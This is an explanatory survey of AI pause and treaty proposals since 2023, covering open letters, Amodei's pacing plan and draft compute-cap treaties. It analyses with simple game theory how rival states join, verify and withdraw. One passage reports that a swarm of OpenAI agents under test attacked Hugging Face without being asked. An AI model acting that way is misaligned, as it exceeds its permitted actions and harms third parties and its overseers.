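# International AI pause and treaty proposals since 2023, and what each requires of rival states

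## What a joining provision is and why rivals matter

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and AI developers have proposed international agreements to pause or ban the most dangerous kinds of AI development. A pause, or moratorium, halts some defined kind of development, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Many of the proposals target superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which their authors believe nobody yet knows how to build safely. The texts range from a few paragraphs to complete draft treaties with definitions, inspectors and rules for withdrawal.

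These proposals share one difficulty, which is that a country or company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a rival. A proposal deals with this in its joining provisions, the terms that settle who must or may join, how they join, and what follows for those who stay out. In most treaties these terms are routine and come near the end. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early full draft, puts signature, ratification and withdrawal under "logistics", next to the list of official languages. Joining provisions matter much more in an AI treaty, because a halt may achieve little if one capable rival ignores it.

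### Wanting a pause and refusing to pause alone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe AI developers who fear a catastrophe but race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem. Their example is Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. Governments face the same problem. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) urges the United States to pause at once on its own, since nearly all the leading companies are there, but does not expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue.

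Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that China, too, would have every reason to break the deal if it held back its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly continuing. She argues that restraint makes sense for either side only when it is confident enough that the other has also accepted limits.

How confident a state needs to be that its rival will stop depends on what it could gain by racing alone. Suppose two rival states can each stop or race. In arbitrary units, each gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. If only one stops, it gets 0, and the one that races gets either 2 or 4, which this example leaves open.

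| Own choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race, where racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Race, where racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |

With a prize of 2, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival stops, stopping earns it 3 and racing earns it 2; if the rival races, stopping earns it 0 and racing earns it 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants the joint halt but stops only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If a state puts the chance that its rival stops at *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* exceeds one half. Two states that both want a pause can therefore keep racing forever if each thinks the other is slightly more likely to race than to stop.

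The position is much worse with a prize of 4, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival stops, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and end with 1 each, when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, because even a state certain that its rival will stop does better by racing.

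Suppose each state can now promise to stop once its rival has made the same promise. A state that makes this promise keeps racing until its rival joins. If the rival never joins, both keep racing and get 1, as they would have anyway. If the rival joins, both stop and get 3. Under either prize, the promise therefore removes the risk of stopping alone and getting 0, provided that states that join keep their word.

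That proviso is harmless when the prize is 2, since a state that cheated after joining would get 2 instead of 3. When the prize is 4, a state gains 1 by racing in secret for as long as the other keeps its promise, and the honest state gets the 0 it joined to avoid. So the promise needs verification (checks that each party is keeping the agreement) and a penalty for cheating. Suppose that a state caught cheating in time returns to the common race, with its payoff of 1. Cheating is then worse on average than complying once the chance of detection exceeds one in three, or seven in nine if the prize is 10. Wagman similarly argues that perfect verification is impossible, so a pact should make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that states do better by complying.

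Which prize is realistic depends on what one believes about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals are not those of its makers) would plausibly kill everyone, including its builders, so they call the incentive to cheat illusory. They also grant that an obedient superintelligence might bring unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and that possibility is the case for a prize of 4 or far more. Governments may disagree. If Washington saw a prize of 2 and Beijing a prize of 4, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. The same would happen if their views were swapped. A government that sincerely wants a joint halt therefore has to worry about its rival's beliefs as well as its own.

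A pause by only two states is also not enough. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped together without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would then be in the same position as a state that had stopped alone.

### The vocabulary of joining

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Under the drafts discussed here, states join rather than companies, and each state that joins must stop the companies within its jurisdiction.

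Joining a treaty usually takes two steps, signature and ratification. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, if a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state. Signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process and, in the meantime, obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

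A treaty enters into force when its duties begin to bind the states that have ratified it. The text normally specifies when this happens. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications, and some also require that certain states be among them or add a waiting period. Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, whichever two states those were. If the text doesn't specify this, the default is that every state that negotiated the treaty must first agree to be bound.

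A party is a state that has agreed to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a non-party. A state can ratify and still have no duty to halt anything, because too few others have ratified. This delay lets a state commit to stopping only once others have joined. How well it protects that state depends on which ratifications bring the treaty into force. If any two are enough, a country that ratifies early may have to halt while its main rival is still outside. A named-state requirement guards against this by providing that the treaty cannot take effect, or cannot work, without particular states, here usually the United States and China.

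A treaty also has to define what its parties must stop, and most of the proposals do so with a compute threshold. This is a limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetical steps, that a computer performs to train an AI system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, says these thresholds are popular because systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable and because authorities can detect and count chips. It treats the threshold as a first filter for risky systems and an imperfect measure of the risk itself.

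An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both Miotti's draft and MIRI's, would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them about 12 days. The two limits can still differ slightly, since Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert to a 16-bit equivalent where that gives the higher count. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a threshold agreed at signature would permit much stronger systems if ratification took three years.

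### Who must join, what starts the halt and what ends it

The word "conditional" causes trouble in this field, because a pause can depend on three quite separate things.

An entry condition sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. Whether the condition is met does not depend on the state of AI technology.

A danger trigger is a finding about AI risk that obliges states that have already joined to halt. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies on one. Its parties would pause a system's development when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judge its risk unacceptable. Wagman would have governments agree on earlier warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself. Neither kind of trigger binds a rival that never joined. Scholefield and colleagues judge that the treaty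 would have to include the United States and China to be effective. But unless the drafters made the two countries' membership a condition for the treaty to take effect, it could be in force without binding either of them.

An ending condition sets when the halt is over. It may be a date, but more often it is a standard of safety. In Miotti's draft, an international agency may lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. PauseAI requires democratic control as well as safety, and accepts that the halt would be permanent if the technical safety problem can't be solved. Withdrawal differs from ending the halt because a single state can leave while the halt continues for everyone else.

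A proposal can have one of these conditions without the others. Miotti's draft has an entry condition and an ending condition but no danger trigger, so its ban on training above the threshold applies from the first day. In the two-state example, an entry condition that names the rival removes the risk of getting 0 for moving first. A danger trigger makes joining easier, because a state that signs up may have years before it must stop anything. But a finding of danger is likely to come when systems have become very powerful, which is also when a government that doubts the finding may see the most to gain from racing alone.

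### The documents in order of date

The documents differ in how finished they are. Some are calls for a halt or slowdown, without treaty text. Others are outlines, which describe the main terms of an agreement in ordinary prose. The most finished are drafts with numbered articles, which governments could in principle negotiate line by line.

- March 2023: the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and quoted by the German broadcaster DW, was a call to all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
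- November 2023: Miotti's text, which he wrote with Akash Wasil, is a draft treaty for a worldwide limit on the compute used to develop AI.
- 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is an outline of a twenty-year halt and of the institutions to follow it.
- October 2024: PauseAI's proposal, in its version of 9 October, is an outline of a treaty for all members of the United Nations.
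- March 2025: the paper by Scholefield and colleagues is an outline of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an idea that their organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, had first published in *Time* in 2024.
- September 2025: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a draft of fifteen articles against the building of superintelligence.
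- November 2025: the agreement by Scher and colleagues is a draft that reuses much of the September text and puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition.
- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is a call to slow development through action inside companies, among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, with China included.

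## Calls for all leading developers to stop together

The simplest proposals ask the leading developers to stop together and leave any treaty for later. The main argument for that order is speed, since governments can take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, while a company can halt a training run the same day. There were also few companies to persuade. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) notes that the first letter addressed only "a very small pool" of developers.

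A public call might be enough by itself if the developers are in an assurance game, like the one with a prize of 2, where each side stops once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop too. If senior people at every company sign the same letter, each company has more reason to expect the others to stop. In the game with a prize of 4, that expectation does not change either side's decision.

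A halt by request also becomes harder to arrange as the number of companies grows. Suppose a developer has four rivals that decide independently, and one holdout is enough to spoil the halt. Each rival must then be about 84% likely to stop for there to be an even chance that all four do. With two rivals, 71% is enough. Such a halt is therefore easiest to arrange early, while few developers are at the frontier.

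### The six-month letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 and became public a week later. Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months".

The pause was to last at least six months. During that time, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not explain what should happen if the protocols weren't ready in time. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which might mean a halt of many years. But a company that resumed in the seventh month with no protocols in place would still have met the main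 request.

"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply because the letter contains no measure of power. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute wrote of models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a small model can outperform a larger one. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the compute it used, so its competitors could not know exactly where the limit was. Under this limit, OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while a company behind it could have kept training until it caught up. All of them could have continued other research and kept selling existing systems.

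The pause was to be "public and verifiable", so someone outside each company would have to be able to check that the company had paused. The signatories did not say who would do this, what an inspector would look at, or who would declare that everyone had stopped.

The pause was also to "include all key actors", but the signatories didn't list them or say how to identify them. A Chinese laboratory a year behind OpenAI might or might not count, and so might a start-up that had raised a great deal of money but trained nothing yet. It is also unclear whether the phrase sets a condition. It may mean that each lab should stop immediately and that the signatories merely hoped all would, in which case a lab that complied could be the only one to stop. It may instead mean that no lab need stop until all the key actors do, so that a single refusal would free the rest to continue. The word "immediately"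 supports the first reading, but a company worried about its rivals would naturally choose the second.

The signatories wrote that if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". They did not set a deadline, name any government, or say whether labs that had already stopped should wait in the meantime. A government can order a halt only within its own jurisdiction. If the United States had acted alone, American companies would no longer have had to fear that their domestic rivals would continue, but the country would have had the same fear about China.

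As evidence that such restraint is possible, the signatories pointed to human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. These cases show that societies can hold back from something technically possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI in 2023, when companies were already competing to sell it to millions of people. The signatories also responded to OpenAI's statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, writing that "that point is now".

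When the letter came out, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The number of signatures grew from 1,125 in an early report by Business Insider to 31,810. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Elon Musk signed, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not. It also reports that researchers such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell opposed the letter, arguing that it neglected present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical future threats. No leading developer announced a pause in response and no government imposed one, so it was never tested whether one developer's refusal would have released the others.

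More than three years later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could have used it well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing about the other measures the signatories wanted, such as regulators, an auditing system and a way to track large pools of computing power. None of these required a more capable model to study, and all of them would have been useful once models became more capable.

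### Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium

On the day the letter became public, TIME published a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been working on advanced AI since 2001 and whose institute, MIRI, wrote the 2025 draft agreements. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) agreed that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone unless researchers first made scientific advances that were nowhere in sight.

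He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Futurism quotes his demand to "shut down all the large GPU clusters", the halls of specialised chips on which companies train their strongest models. Under his proposal, multinational agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreements built such a cluster anyway, he wanted other states to be willing to destroy it by force, even at some risk of nuclear war.

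Yudkowsky's proposal settles most of what the six-month letter left open. Anyone with a large cluster is a key actor, governments decide whether that actor has stopped, and one actor's refusal does not free the others to continue. If, as he believes, any superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains by racing alone. But stopping alone gives no protection either, since a rival's system would be just as deadly. He needs force only against governments that do not share this belief, and those are the governments most likely to see an attack on a data centre as an ordinary act of war.

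Yudkowsky left everything to governments and made no promises on behalf of any company. He did not expect governments to agree. He wrote that he would regard such a change of policy as a miracle, and that it could happen only if policymakers came to believe that business as usual would kill their own children. His stated purpose was to tell newly worried people honestly what a halt would take. The article can do that even if no government acts on it, but it would then do nothing to reassure a state considering whether to stop first.

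### From a ban to the means of slowing down

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, though its website dates the statement to 22 September. According to the institute's summary, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not target GPT-4 or its successors. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter received.

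The statement would end the ban when scientists agree and the public has accepted the plan, rather than after a fixed period, so it avoids the question of what happens when a six-month pause runs out. But somebody would have to judge when those conditions are met, and a worldwide ban would have to settle which countries' scientists and public count. The Chinese government might declare both conditions met while the American government did not. The statement commits companies to nothing, and they could keep training stronger models that fell short of superintelligence. A prohibition that covers rival states would need lawmakers in several countries to pass it. The statement is best understood as a public show of support for the goal, and it leaves the terms on which countries would join to whoever drafts the ban.

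*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, makes a more modest request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI progress deliberately. The signatories, who include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, believe that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They add that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

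The statement doesn't call for a halt or commit any employer to anything. Zvi Mowshowitz supports it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stresses that the signatories want to prepare for coordination without changing the pace of development now. The US government would act first. Other governments would have to join for the effort to be international, but the signatories don't name them or explain what would persuade them to join.

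The statement binds nobody, as its signatories know, and several explained what they hoped it would achieve instead. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Two executives may each privately want a slowdown but assume the other would laugh at the idea. Once both have signed publicly, neither can keep assuming that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In that situation, learning about the others' views can change what each is prepared to do.

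Others signed to prepare for a possible slowdown. OpenAI's Dean Ball did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed anyway because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

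The objection misses much of what the signatories were trying to do, but it is correct, and it limits what they can have achieved. They made it common knowledge that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that their companies would use it. Support was also uneven. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Musk's company xAI was absent, which matters more to other developers than the total if one holdout can spoil a halt.

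Two of the employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and hoped to help build the tools with the US government and other labs. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

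### Amodei's three steps and what the other companies did

Amodei went further in September, after two developments changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but says this "does not mean halting model training".

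His first step is the only one he promised to take alone. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff. The evaluators would fill a gap in the 2023 letter, because a "verifiable" pause needs someone able to verify it. However, admitting evaluators does not commit a company to slowing down.

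In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so this step also needs government help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. He would rather have regulation of all American frontier companies, because it also covers "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start on voluntary standards in parallel.

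For the third step, Amodei needs other governments, including China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the American-Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering ordinary questions.

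Amodei would keep advanced chips from China and make it harder to steal or copy American models. In terms of the two-state example, he wants to reduce what China could gain by racing while America slows. That makes it safer for the United States to slow down first, but it gives China little reason to follow and might persuade Beijing that the slowdown is a way of preserving an American lead.

The leading companies answered within two days. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still had to be worked out. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold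 new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Of the three, only Altman matched a specific commitment, the one that does not require anyone to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether.

Critics also asked who benefits when the leading developer proposes slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is currently ahead, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. The American Conservative expects rules of this kind to produce a cartel, because established companies can bear the costs more easily than newcomers can. Even if Amodei is sincere, a rival who sees the proposal as a way to preserve the current ranking has a reason to refuse.

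By the end of November Anthropic had, on its own, put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from a hostile site, includes Amodei's estimate that a leading American developer seldom has more than a few months' advantage over the next, and that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By that estimate, six weeks uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, and a six-month pause, taken alone, would use up at least half and perhaps all of it. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to the same article.

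Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposes would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Even these totals overstate the delay, since the company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

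The evaluators have also started work, but Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them full employee access, partly to protect intellectual property.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, which are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ceased to believe the last of these. Only the first reason disappears if everyone stops together. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to state plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, Anthropic is waiting for assurance about its rivals, which a good enough treaty could provide, but if he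 would not, Anthropic would oppose a halt even if every rival joined.

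## Treaties open to every state: the 2023 compute cap and PauseAI's proposal

A company can promise only for itself, but a treaty can oblige rival governments to stop their companies too. Several of the people who first drafted AI treaties, in 2023, wanted every state to join. A pause seems to need fewer members than that, since very few organisations could then train a frontier model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips.

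The number was unlikely to stay that small. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a system that takes a thousand H100 chips 12 days to train could be trained on a single chip in the same time a little over six years later. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. A halt that lasts until researchers solve the safety problem may still be in force by then, and a single developer in almost any country could break it.

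### One laboratory and a moratorium for everyone else

Hausenloy and colleagues published their proposal in October 2023, a month before Miotti and Akash Wasil published their draft treaty on a compute cap. Hausenloy's group wanted a single international laboratory to do all research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else from doing this research, but developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

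Each member state would order cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to refuse training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP. The authors thought this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' training runs. Member states would also have to check each other's enforcement. But a developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider, and in 2023 most companies could buy advanced chips without anyone tracking the chips. For a lasting moratorium, the authors also wanted member states to monitor hardware, for example through a directory of chips.

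The laboratory's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, undergo strict background checks and risk prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral site such as Singapore.

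Any state could join, and all members would share the benefits. The paper predicted that the first benefits would be scientific results like those of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory could give such results to every member at almost no extra cost. Later, if it built safe general systems, members would share the economic gains. But membership would not give a state access to the secret research. The paper called for "broad participation in the moratorium" and much narrower participation in the most advanced work, for which the laboratory would select people by expertise and security checks.

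Members would use export controls to deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty and to members that broke its rules.

These terms could change the two-state example. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and a share in the laboratory's results raises the value of a joint halt from 3 to 5. A state that expects its rival to stop would then do better by stopping too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Export controls instead make it harder to win the prize alone.

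But the added 2 is uncertain, because the laboratory would deliver general systems only if it could prove them safe. A state that thinks the laboratory has less than an even chance of success would value the joint halt at less than 4 and would still prefer to race alone. Equal shares would also favor countries with no frontier developer, which would give up very little and gain access to discoveries they could not have made, while the United States would give up its existing lead.

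The exemption for the laboratory is also hard to reconcile with the reason for the moratorium. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international team doesn't know either, and protecting the system from theft doesn't make it safer. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that the team would be free of commercial pressure and therefore able to stop. That depends on member governments agreeing on when a proof is good enough, though each might hope to be the first to use the result.

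The 2023 open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes a milder version. Its signatories wanted compute thresholds that fall over time, a commission to monitor compliance and a shared safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. They also wanted people to have access to safe AI models through APIs, which let other software use a model, to reduce the incentive to race. A state that can already use a strong model has less to gain from building its own, though it may worry that the owner will cut off its access.

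Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside but sketched two ways to begin. In the first, powerful states such as the United States and China champion the project with an initial group of supporters and promise early on that every other country can take part. In the second, the United States and a few other countries with authority over most advanced AI development impose national moratoria, which later become the basis of a treaty. The second route was easier to defend in 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues could describe the leading developers as a handful of American companies, but even then it required the first countries to stop development before they had any assurance that others would do the same.

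### The Moratorium Threshold and the Danger Threshold

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil combined the consortium with a global compute cap. They argued that the cap would let the laboratory study how to control powerful systems without being drawn into a race. In November they developed the cap into a full draft treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Miotti also co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), which outlines a twenty-year halt.

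The draft sets two compute limits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, each party must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between the Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, and the Moratorium Threshold, a developer may proceed if it can show that it follows suitable safeguards. Miotti and Wasil's examples include information security, estimates of accident probability, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, so a developer could not avoid the treaty by finding a more efficient method.

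Because the cap covers "possession and use", it is much stricter than the six-month letter, which would have let companies keep selling GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but if it was around 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold PauseAI later chose for models "more powerful than GPT-4", then it was about ten times the limit. The United States would have had to make OpenAI withdraw a product that many people were already using. A government that joined later would have had to force more withdrawals, since companies kept training larger models.

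The lower limit covers far more people. A university group with a single H100 running at its rated speed could cross the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ operations in about 12 days. Few states had a developer that the ban would stop, but a great many had someone they would have to regulate, so joining would have required most members to write and enforce rules rather than halt anything.

Miotti and Wasil knew that fixed limits would go out of date. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and an international agency, once established, would adjust both limits. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the parties would have to lower the Moratorium Threshold to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years to keep it at the same level of capability. The draft has no voting rule for such changes. A unanimity rule would let one party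 with a large AI industry keep the limit where it was, while a majority rule could bind that party to a much stricter ban than the one it had ratified.

### Emergency plans and an agency still to come

Each party would have to prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly. The tests should show that the government can quickly detect and stop dangerous development, for example by interrupting a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. They should also show that the government can stop a dangerous model from spreading, perhaps by cutting off API access. A government could run such tests before any treaty existed, and a rival that watched one would learn whether the government was able to keep a promise to halt.

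The rest of the enforcement system is much less complete. Parties would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the draft does not specify how many chips that means. Its definition of advanced hardware covers any chip that developers can use to build a system above the Danger Threshold, including a single H100. Parties would also accept that independent evaluators will need to investigate on their territory, but would promise only to negotiate the rules in good faith.

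The agency, which is also open to negotiation, would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful systems and decide when the evidence of safety was strong enough to lift the moratorium. Miotti and Wasil did not carry over the consortium's exemption from the ban, so the country that hosted the agency would have to prohibit systems above the threshold like every other party. The agency might therefore have to gather its evidence from smaller systems, or the parties might have to write an exemption later.

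States would therefore have to halt before anyone had the power to inspect them. That might be tolerable with a prize of 2, but with a prize of 4, honest states would be relying on promises nobody could check until the negotiations ended.

Until the agency existed, a party that suspected someone of building a dangerous system would report the suspicion to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The Council could act against a secret laboratory in a small country, but hardly against one that the US or Chinese government wanted to protect. The draft also provides for a hotline between national leaders, which might be more useful in a dispute between the two countries.

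Miotti and Wasil also left out the consortium's treatment of outsiders. Under their draft, parties would work to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally rather than among members, and nothing requires them to withhold chips from states that refuse to join. Poorer countries might well prefer this more generous arrangement, but a state could refuse to join, keep training large models, and still expect a share of whatever the members produced.

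### When two ratifications are enough

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is open to every state, but it takes effect 60 days after any two have ratified it. For a state that joins after that, the duties begin 30 days after it deposits its ratification with the UN Secretary-General.

A low number helps because no government can prevent the others from starting. Two willing states could open the annual conference and begin negotiating the agency. If neither had a frontier developer, they would lose little by complying. Other governments could also watch the treaty work before deciding whether to join.

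Joining is difficult for a leading state because it may have to stop before its rivals do. If a small country ratified first and the United States second, the American government would have to stop its companies sixty days later, even if China had not signed. It could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and a Chinese rush to build superintelligence would surely qualify. But withdrawal takes effect only after six months' notice. The wording follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up with a paused United States, so the American lead might be gone before withdrawal took effect.

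Requiring more ratifications would not solve this. Even if the treaty needed fifty, fifty countries without a frontier developer could bring it into force. If the United States then joined, it would be the only country with a frontier developer bound by the treaty.

The two rivals could protect themselves without changing the treaty's text by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day. Their duties would then begin together, whether or not the treaty was already in force. Deposits are public, so each government could check that the other had made its deposit. Neither would face the danger of going first, but one could still cheat afterwards. The decisive bargain would also take place between two governments, outside a treaty that is formally open to all.

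In 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, ran a competition for students to turn Yudkowsky's TIME article into a treaty. The brief called for governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, ban the training of models with more than 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and make AGI development a crime. One reader pointed out that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was already over this limit. The competition drew 43 entries, and Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee won first place.

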